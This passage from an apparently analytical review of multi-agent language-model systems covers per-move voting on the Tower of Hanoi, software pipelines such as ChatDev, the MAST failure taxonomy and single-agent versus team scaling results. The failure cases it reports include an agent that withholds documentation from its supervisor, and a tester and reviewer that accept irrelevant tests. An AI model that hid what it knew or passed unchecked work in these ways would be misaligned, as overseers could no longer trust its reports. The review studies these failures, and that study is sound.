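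HiMAP-Travel and Multi² limit how much the top agent has to read in different ways. A HiMAP-Travel worker reports a failure in three fields, which adds little to the orchestrator's context. But a report that something is unavailable doesn't include what the worker tried. Multi²'s planner sees all the commands so far but only the latest observation. At a few words per command, the list is manageable over 50 steps but would become long over thousands. The planner also can't go back to an earlier observation that mattered.

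*StackPlanner* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) pairs a central orchestrator with a system for managing its memory of tasks and past experience. As with any shortened context, the hard part is choosing what to keep. For the Rockford trip, an orchestrator could safely drop the restaurants that workers rejected, but it would need to keep the fact that there was no flight home, or it might propose the same plan again.

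The scratchpad results of Khanal and colleagues aren't encouraging, but an orchestrator may have an easier job, because the end of each sub-task is a natural point to condense the record. To test this, researchers would need to run the same orchestrator with and without managed memory on tasks long enough to fill its context. The experiments on TDP and Multi² are far too short for that. Li and colleagues stopped every run after at most 60 steps, and Multi²'s longest ScienceWorld tasks averaged about 50.

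## Splitting a task into checked steps: the million-step Tower of Hanoi

Splitting a task into parts does not by itself make success more likely. The probabilities multiply as they do for single steps, so if each of n parts succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, likewise defines a chain of steps as one whose final answer is correct only if every stage produces something the next stage can use.

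### What a check and a retry add

Khanal and colleagues overstate the benefit of splitting. They argue that cutting a very long task into short, independent parts raises the success rate towards the rate on a single short task, which for DeepSeek V3 would mean a rise from 79.8% to 92.9%. Their formula divides pⁿ by pⁿ⁻¹, which leaves p, the probability that the last part succeeds once all the others have. The whole task succeeds less often than that: with four parts at 92.9% each, it succeeds about 74% of the time, which is worse than the 79.8% DeepSeek V3 achieved without splitting.

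Four parts is also a low estimate. The very long tasks take a person at least two hours and the short ones at most five minutes, so a better estimate might be 24, which gives 17%. The parts of a real task may be easier than the benchmark's short tasks, so these figures are rough.

Splitting could still help a little if starting each part afresh stops an agent from repeating its earlier mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, Khanal and colleagues use the power rule to predict how Qwen3 30B should do on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. If each of four parts has a 75.8% chance of success, the whole task has a 33% chance. The model scored 22%, so fresh starts might recover the missing 11 points. On the very long tasks, where they claim a gain of 41.5 points for this model, it already scored 34%, and the same calculation predicts no gain.

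Suppose that software tests each part, catches every mistake and lets the agent try once more. A DeepSeek V3 part then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.5% of the time (0.071²) if the attempts are independent. A task with four parts then succeeds 98% of the time, and one with 24 parts succeeds 89% of the time. The retries add little work because the agent needs 1.07 attempts per part on average, though every attempt also needs a check.

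The improvement depends on how reliably the check catches mistakes. If it misses half of them, the 98% falls to 86%. Retrying also doesn't help if the second attempt always repeats the first one's mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, similarly argues that success depends more on noticing and recovering from failure than on how well the model performs each step.

### One call per move

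In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps. Their system, MAKER, solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

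MAKER makes a separate call to a model for each move. The prompt gives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a simple strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the new positions, which the software passes to the next call. The prompt leaves out all moves before the previous one, so it contains no long record of mistakes that could lead to the imitation Sinha and colleagues measured.

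The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. It could often repair the format, but Meyerson and colleagues found that such answers tend to come from faulty reasoning. About one in ten answers above roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. In one example, the model overlooks that disk 1 is on top of disk 2. It concludes that there are three legal moves, although the instructions specify exactly one, and goes back and forth over the contradiction until it hits a limit of 2,048 tokens. Discarding the answer keeps this breakdown within a single call from affecting the rest of the run.

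The remaining answers are votes. The software keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a correct answer has probability p, greater than 0.5, and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the probability of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

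| Required lead (k) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This assumes that errors are independent.

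Splitting the task matters because it makes voting practical. If one call had to write 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and it would take a very large number of calls to get two that matched.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves. Small models without extended reasoning had error rates comparable to those of more advanced models, so a cheap model would do. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one hosting that model. They therefore chose gpt-4.1-mini, which by their estimate saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. With k = 3, the run needed more than 3.1 million calls. Even at only 256 tokens per answer, the length of the short sample they publish, that would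 be about 800 million tokens of output.

MAKER got every move right. With k = 3 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, so this result was expected. Nearly all the moves needed only the first few votes.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. In the published wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg, where it would have landed on disk 2. One of these answers recorded disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and another recorded it at the top. The software counts only identical answers together, so it counted the same wrong move as two different answers, which made it easier for the correct answer to win.

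Errors were not fully independent elsewhere either. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers eliminated some of these shared errors, which was the filter's main benefit, since long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

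Voting is a weaker safeguard than the check in the earlier arithmetic. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes voting as random redundancy, in contrast to a test that settles whether a claim is true. The move of disk 13 broke the rules, so an ordinary program could have rejected it immediately. Meyerson and colleagues left such tools out to see how far the models could go by themselves.

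### Where voting stops working

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt included the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Each move has exactly one right answer, and three short lists of numbers describe the full state of the puzzle. A report on cargo bikes has none of these advantages. Two good versions of a paragraph won't match word for word, and the next paragraph may depend on something from any of several hundred web pages.

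*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) applies a looser standard to the Tower of Hanoi, accepting any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal, so a detour isn't an error. Several moves may then be acceptable at the same point, and a vote could split between them.

A single difficult step is a more serious problem. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one model call per move on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides on a one-dimensional board. They again supplied the strategy and required a lead of three votes, but left out MAKER's filter for suspicious answers. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of its runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though the 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves.

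Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 40%, it wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when the winner needs a lead of ten. The errors came mainly from long rows of identical pieces, where o4-mini tended to drop one as it wrote out the new board. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that a filter like MAKER's would reliably catch these errors, because the model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

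Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when it needs it. The software first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies match. If they differ, it asks the model to predict eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards predictions that contradict the move already made and takes a vote among the rest. With LEAD, o4-mini completed 56% of runs with 12 pieces a side and 76% with 13. At 13 pieces, a solution took about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting.

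The extra context helps because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. This counts against the idea that an agent should see as little as possible. Still, some isolation was useful, since one call per move generally did better than restarting the model with a clean context whenever it chose to stop, except with GPT-5.2 on the harder puzzles.

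Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves. A vote among several models might therefore catch errors that copies of one model share. Anthropic blamed such shared errors for its shop manager's failures.

### Voting on office work

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this kind of mixed vote to match invoices, route customer requests and analyse contracts. They work at Lyzr, which sells agent software. A planner splits each task into small actions. For each action, the system then makes five calls to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and groups answers with similar meanings. The largest group wins if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise the system asks for more answers, up to 13.

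Grouping answers by meaning removes the need for identical wording, but it might also put two invoice totals that differ by one digit in the same group. A model then picks the best answer from the winning group, which could correct some of these errors.

In the reported results, splitting the work left the error rate per action at 5%, the same as for a single GPT-4o-mini, which agrees with the arithmetic. A five-way vote cut the rate to 0.11%, and allowing up to 13 votes cut it to 3.4 errors per million actions.

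The last figure is hard to believe. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors at about 0.08 when the models come from different families. By their own formula for correlated errors, the error rate could then be as high as 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million, however many models vote. Three matching wrong answers out of five also reach the 60% threshold, so the system would accept them without asking for more. Measuring a rate as low as 3.4 per million would also require knowing the right answers for at least a million or so actions. Patel and colleagues do acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

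### Tasks that first need a plan

Meyerson and colleagues also made a small start on tasks where the steps are not given. They used a more general version of MAKER to multiply large numbers. Agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and other agents vote on the proposals. The system repeats this on each half up to a set depth and solves the smallest pieces, then agents vote on how to combine the results. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role and enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication still has one right answer, and the method for splitting it is well known.

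Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a bad plan can make every later step useless. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one agent breaks a proof into precise intermediate claims and marks which claims depend on others and which are hardest. Another agent writes the full proof, and separate verifiers check that it follows the plan and that its reasoning holds.

When a proof fails, QED can try the same plan again, revise it or start over with a new one. It limits the number of attempts at each level, for example to three proofs per version of the plan, so it can't loop forever. MAKER, by contrast, never revises or replaces its strategy. But QED's verifiers are also agents, and they may accept a false step for the same reasons that the prover wrote it.

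*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), another system for research in mathematics, also breaks problems into parts that depend on each other. Its instructions tell the planner to avoid tiny bookkeeping steps and make every part mathematically meaningful, which is nearly the opposite of MAKER's approach. Two answers are less likely to match when the parts are larger, so a system like this needs a way to judge an argument on its merits. The planner must also state any unproven link between parts as a separate problem, so that a later section can't rely on it unnoticed.

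Different fields therefore need different checks. *Odds Law* pairs mathematical proof with a proof checker and software with a test suite, but lists no verifier for a jury, which has to rely on a majority vote. Much of the work people want to give long-running agents, such as writing a market report or running a shop, is more like the jury's.

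## Sequential pipelines and failures at the handover between agents

Most software has no single right version for a vote to pick. Software companies instead divide the work into stages that each end in something another person can check, such as a list of requirements, a design or a set of tests. In 2023, two research systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, copied this arrangement with language models. They became the standard examples of a sequential pipeline.

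### A software company made of agents

A user might ask MetaGPT for a two-player terminal chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". An agent acting as product manager turns the request into a requirements document. An architect uses the document to list the files, data structures and interfaces the program needs. A project manager divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. Each agent posts its output to a shared message pool, and the others retrieve the messages relevant to their roles.

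ChatDev runs a chain of two-agent conversations. A chief executive and a chief product officer decide what to build, and a chief technology officer and a programmer turn that into code. A reviewer and then a tester raise objections with the programmer. Each conversation has one subject, and its outcome is the starting point for the next.

The fixed order was meant to stop a model from writing code before anyone had settled what the program should do, and to stop agents from chatting freely and building on each other's inventions, as Claudius and Seymour Cash later did overnight. Requiring a stage to end in a document gives its agent a definite stopping point, which should reduce loops and drift. But the next agent treats that document as its instructions, so a mistake in it looks like a requirement.

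*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatDev run in which the user explicitly asked for a chess game that accepted chess notation. The program went through all the later stages without this feature, and the finished version accepted pairs of board coordinates instead.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

That paper introduced MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. Six experts took part in the study, which began with about 150 runs from five frameworks. They described what had gone wrong in each run without using a preset list of categories, then compared the descriptions and merged similar ones until further runs added nothing new. Three of them then labelled the same runs separately and refined the definitions until they agreed closely (κ = 0.88).

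A language model, given the definitions and some examples, labelled all 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels (κ = 0.77). The released dataset, MAD, covers eight benchmarks and five language models.

| Group | Share of failures | Types, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
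| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), leaving the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and a single run can contribute several. Repeated steps and leaving the task, the types closest to loops and objective drift, together make up 23%. Dividing the work among agents therefore doesn't eliminate breakdowns. MAST can't show whether it makes them less common, because the collection has no matching runs by single agents.

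The group names also suggest causes that the labels don't establish. For instance, repeated steps count as a fault of system design, but the lone agents in the vending-machine simulation repeated themselves too.

In one published run, a supervisor agent needs contact details from a phone app and tells another agent to log in with an email address. That agent reads in the app's documentation that the user name should be a phone number, but tries the email address anyway. When the login fails, it doesn't tell the supervisor what it read, although doing so could have saved the task, and the supervisor doesn't ask. After several more failed logins, the supervisor marks the task as failed.

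This team had a supervisor and so wasn't a plain pipeline, but the same thing happens between pipeline roles. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from MAST's data in which agents had to build a command-line tool for transferring files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read that request, but it added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number. In the next review, the reviewer accepted those tests, which were correct for the squaring function. The exchange between the two agents was coherent, but neither had tested the file transfers.

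### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev, which had solved 8 of 32 programming tasks. Its product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had covered all the user's conditions. In one repair, the researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. ChatDev then solved 11 of the 32 tasks.

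The other repair changed the structure so that work could go back to an earlier stage. The run ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. This version solved 13 tasks, or 40.6%, up from 25.0% for the original. Because the chief technology officer could refuse work, this version was a hierarchy, so the result slightly favours hierarchy over a fixed sequence. But the gain is only five tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and extra rounds of review require extra computation.

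Cemri and colleagues take the repairs as support for their claim that better models alone will not fix these systems. They compare the systems to badly designed organisations, which can fail even when their people are capable. The repairs show that design matters, since the model stayed the same, but they don't show how a better model would have performed with the old design.

The paper's own comparison of models suggests otherwise, because a stronger model failed far less often. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST's categories to later runs, also found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the other models it tested. Many of the failures classified in MAST as misalignment between agents look like poor judgement by one of them. A more capable model might well have told the supervisor about the phone number.

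Still, no model can send work back in a plain pipeline, however good it is, and ChatDev's second repair removed that limit.

### Thin evidence and a firm forecast

A pipeline might also make weak evidence look stronger as it passes from agent to agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report a case of this from a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Five teams, all running Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, gave a probability for each of 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. The questions were all settled at least 30 days after the end of the model's training data.

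The pipeline consisted of a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster. There were four other teams: three independent forecasters whose answers the software combined, an orchestrator with three specialists, a group that debated for two rounds, and a group that kept revising until its members nearly agreed. Web search was off, so the agents had only the model's own knowledge, a description of each question and its past prices.

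One question was whether the Buffalo Bills would beat a 7.5-point spread in an American football game. The market probability was 50.2%, and four of the teams answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills beat the spread. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that once the earlier stages write any analysis, the last stage is pushed to commit to a number, even if the analysis rests on no real evidence.

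That is a plausible explanation for one question, but the other 99 don't suggest a general habit. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Team | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per question |
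|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 55,253 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.159 | 0.020 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 36,015 |
| Revision until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 15,113 |

The pipeline had the lowest calibration error of the five teams, which suggests that it did not regularly turn thin evidence into confident forecasts. It also had the best overall score, about level with the market's 0.152. On a question about the price of oil, it gave an 85% probability to an outcome that occurred, while the debating agents argued their forecast down to 12%.

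The differences are small enough to be due to chance. No two teams differed significantly in a paired test, and the calibration figures are based on about ten questions per probability band. On the football question, the pipeline had a squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the others, and that one question is enough to explain why the pipeline scored worst on the 17 sports questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made their predictions in advance. They predicted that everything in the pipeline would depend on the first stage, but almost any result would fit that prediction. Their prediction that the orchestrator would improve calibration was easier to refute, and the orchestrator did worse than every team except the one that kept revising until its agents agreed. They didn't test an agent working alone, so the experiment can't show whether any of the teams was better than that.

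### One faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al.) compares how teams in a line, flat teams of equals and hierarchies perform when one agent deliberately makes mistakes. The hierarchies lost the least performance.

The structures may explain this. In a sequential pipeline, each agent sees only one version of the work and has no other to compare it with. Agents of equal rank can object to a mistake, but none of them is responsible for settling the dispute. An agent above several others can compare their outputs and reject any that disagrees with the rest.

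That advantage disappears if the top agent is the faulty one. A planted fault is also easier to catch than many natural ones, because it affects only one agent and the others can still notice it, whereas Claudius and Cash shared blind spots. How far ordinary errors spread through a team has to be measured separately, and a fair comparison must give each structure the same amount of computation.

### Whether each structure has its own faults

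If each team structure failed in a different way, a developer could choose the one whose failures do the least damage, or add a check where failures are likely. Liu and colleagues looked for such patterns in 851 of MAST's runs. They sorted the runs into 256 from layered teams, which pass work forward, 165 from centralised teams, which have a hub, and 430 from teams that share a pool of messages. They then compared how often each type of failure occurred in each structure with the frequency expected if structure made no difference.

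In layered teams, agents withheld information or ignored what another agent had told them more often than expected. Centralised teams had more trouble with checking, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a hub whose standard for success gradually diverges from what its workers are doing. By MAST's definitions, agents in shared pools more often failed to ask for clarification, strayed from the task or acted against their own reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe some of these failure codes differently and call the group semantic drift. They suggest that the pool fills with messages of unclear scope, which agents later reinterpret without saying so.

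A fault that is typical in this sense can still be rare. Withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3% of all failures in MAST, so a pipeline can have unusually many of them and still fail mostly for other reasons.

The association is statistically very strong (χ² = 409.9), but the test has flaws. It treats the data as having four structures when this collection contains only three, and one run can supply several labels that aren't independent. The bigger problem is that structure and framework overlap. MAST contains 430 runs by MetaGPT, the same number that Liu and colleagues count as shared pools. An apparent fault of shared pools could therefore come from MetaGPT's prompts or tasks.

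To separate the two, Liu and colleagues produced 408 runs with a single program that could arrange agents in any of four structures. They report that the patterns remained broadly the same, which is better evidence than the original association. The patterns can also help models identify failures. When a small model was given the structure of a run and the faults typical of that structure, its score for identifying failures doubled from 0.173 to 0.350, where 1 is perfect. A much stronger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399.

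Even the best of those scores is low, so either the models are poor at diagnosis or MAST's labels are hard to reproduce. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that language models acting as judges can disagree about why the same run failed, and that faulty runs often finish without an error message. The broad tendencies are therefore more reliable than the exact share of failures attributed to any one fault.

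Isolating the agents' contexts seems to change the faults again. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which every agent keeps its context private. The failures it lists include a lead agent that stays silent, a task whose scope changes when one agent passes it to another, and delegated work that no agent builds into the result. It leaves out three of MAST's failure types (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) on the grounds that they require a shared process. This is doubtful for repeated steps, since agents working alone also repeat steps.

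The most direct evidence on hierarchy comes from debates, in which agents answer the same question over several rounds and read each other's answers between rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. They also compared set-ups that differed in one respect, using the same questions for each. Hierarchy reduced oscillation, in which the answer switches back and forth, but it did not reduce the overall failure rate. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

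This is a rare case in which a hierarchy made something like a breakdown less common but left the number of correct answers about the same. A debate lasts only a few rounds, though, so the finding may not apply to an agent that edits the same file back and forth for hours.

Mistakes were almost as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors appeared equally often in both groups. The largest difference was in wrong framings that persisted after the first rounds, which appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a group that never abandons a wrong framing will usually end with a wrong answer.

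Access to evidence mattered far more than structure. When Pitre and colleagues let the agents retrieve documents, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

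## One agent against four team structures at equal compute

MAST did not compare its teams with single agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran single agents and teams on the same tasks with the same tools and prompts and, they report, the same amount of computation. This Google and MIT group is different from the one that studied coherence collapse, whose lead author is also named Kim. The first version of the paper covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, and a 2026 revision covers 260.

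### Results by task and structure

The single agent works in one loop for up to ten steps. In an independent team, three agents each attempt the whole task without communicating, and a final step combines their answers. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A centralised team has an orchestrator that directs three workers for up to five rounds. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can message each other.

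Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of the tests. The table shows the relative difference between each team's average success rate and the single agent's. For example, +81% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
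| WorkBench (office software) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −41% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +2% | −6% | −19% |

Hybrid teams gained 73% on financial analysis and lost 39% on PlanCraft, the smallest loss of any team there. Averaged across all benchmarks and structures, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), so the task matters far more than whether one agent or several work on it.

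Financial analysis divides easily among workers who don't have to wait for each other. One can read the news about a company while another reads its regulatory filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. But the independent team, which didn't divide the work, also gained 57%. Most of the benefit on this benchmark may therefore come from making three attempts, with the orchestrator adding less.

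### Why dividing a crafting task hurts

PlanCraft gives an agent an inventory and asks it to make a particular item, in one example a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team gives the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The third worker could have done the first two jobs in a step each, so dividing the work saves almost nothing and adds reports that the agents have to write and read.

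Longer recipes have a worse problem, because each action changes what is left for the next one. Suppose the target is a fence, which takes four planks and two sticks, and the inventory holds six planks. Two planks make four sticks, which leaves the four planks the fence needs. A worker told only to make sticks might use four planks, leaving too few for the fence. HiMAP-Travel needed its monitor to prevent a similar conflict over money.

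Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the token budget, arguing that tracking the inventory uses up most of it and messages between agents then leave too little for reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the independent team exchanged no messages and did worst of all, solving only 17% of the tasks. Its agents may have stopped too early. Across the study, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns, or fewer than four per agent, while a single agent averaged 7.2. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, about seven for each of their four agents, so their losses on PlanCraft probably come more from dividing the work than from stopping early.

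### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread, because the paper has two measures called error amplification. The simpler one compares failure rates:

A = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks the single agent fails

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. A is therefore about 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised teams. It could not reach 17.2 here, because a team that failed every task would have an A below 2.

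The larger figures come from an analysis of the tokens in each run's record, which compares errors made along the way. On this measure, a single agent scores 1 by definition, decentralised teams score 7.8 and hybrid teams score 5.1. Kim and colleagues think orchestrators keep this score down by checking the workers' output before using it, whereas nobody checks an independent agent's work.

That is a reasonable argument for putting an orchestrator over several workers, but not for preferring the orchestrator to a single agent, which had less than a quarter of the amplification and about the same success rate. Some of the difference in amplification may also arise because several agents write more text than one and so have more opportunities to make mistakes. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, amplification had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.66).

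### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop paying once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression, an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the size of the team, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms give the effect of a larger team:

change in predicted success per unit of team size = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

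Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and team size is on a standardised logarithmic scale. Adding agents has no effect when P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers performance. Intuitively, when a single agent already solves most tasks, a team has few failures left to fix, but coordination still adds overhead.

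The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that estimate alone across the interval moves the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The calculation also ignores the other terms that change when a team replaces a single agent.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result and say it holds under two stricter statistical tests (p = 0.004 and p = 0.018). But those values belong to a different term, which shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The term that produces the threshold has p = 0.105 when the test accounts for having only six benchmarks, and p = 0.084 when it accounts for the number of effects tested. Neither meets the usual standard of p < 0.05.

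The individual scores are more persuasive. The coding and command-line benchmarks include 18 comparisons between a single agent and a centralised team using the same model. The team did worse in all nine comparisons where the single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks. In the other nine, the team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. GPT-5 nano, for instance, solved 5% of the software-bug tasks as a single agent and 35% as a team. Each score rests on only 20 tasks, so luck exaggerates the pattern. A single agent that happens to do well is both more likely to reach 45% and harder to beat.

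A team doesn't always help when a single agent scores low, either. Single agents solved only about a third of the web-research and command-line tasks, but adding an orchestrator didn't improve results on web research and made them worse on command-line tasks.

If the pattern holds, better models will need teams on fewer of today's tasks. Planners already helped stronger executors less in the experiments by Wu and colleagues and Si and colleagues. But people also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may start well below 45% again. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research:

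| Model | Single agent | Centralised team | Best of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 48% |

All three models have the same score on the study's index of general ability, yet the two Gemini models gained much more. The gain seems to depend on how well the model does on the particular task, which a developer can find out only by running a single agent first.

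### Choosing a structure in advance

The regression predicts success rates rather poorly. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results held out from fitting. A simpler version with only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed coordination measures add very little.

Even so, Kim and colleagues report that the equation identifies the best structure in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a prediction from model ability alone. The two results are compatible because choosing a structure requires only the right ranking. An equation that predicts 30% for one structure and 20% for another still ranks them correctly if the true figures are 60% and 50%.

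The held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, though, so the equation had already been fitted to other PlanCraft results when it predicted that a single agent would do better there than a team. It did much worse with the three newer models, wrongly predicting each time that the hybrid team would win. A developer with an unfamiliar task should probably not expect accuracy close to 87%.

### How equal the compute was

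Kim and colleagues say they matched every system at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. An even split would leave an orchestrator and three workers with 1,200 tokens each. Matching the budgets is a fair way to test structure, but it may leave each agent with too few tokens, and people usually build a team because they are willing to use more compute.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams did use more compute. Centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as single agents. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers could take 45 (three each in up to five rounds). Centralised teams also had almost the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used roughly three times as many tokens.

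In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) classifies the budgets in this study as only approximately matched and gives a rule for unequal comparisons. A team's gain counts as evidence for coordination only if the single agent used at least as many resources. The comparison rules out a gain if the single agent did at least as well with no more resources than the team. By this rule, the PlanCraft losses are strong evidence against a gain from coordination there, because the single agent won with fewer turns. The 81% gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for the team structure, because a single agent with the same number of turns might have closed part of the gap.

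### Signs of breakdown within a run

Two of the errors that Kim and colleagues tracked are close to symptoms of a breakdown, though they did not count meltdowns, loops or objective drift. One is self-contradiction, where an agent asserts both a claim and its negation, or draws a conclusion that violates its own premises. The rate was 12.3–18.7% at baseline, 16.8% in independent teams and 9.1% in centralised ones. The other is failing to use a fact that the run had already established. That rate was 15.8–25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones.

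This is some of the better evidence that an orchestrator can make such symptoms rarer, even when it leaves the success rate unchanged. But it is indirect, because a single contradiction is a sign of breakdown only if the agent had been working coherently and then stopped, and the counts don't show when in a run the errors occurred. Teams also introduced errors of their own, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

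The runs were too short to show much about long tasks. A single agent had to stop after ten steps, before DeepSeek V3 typically melted down in the tests by Khanal and colleagues. The hierarchy was also shallow, with one orchestrator directly above its workers.

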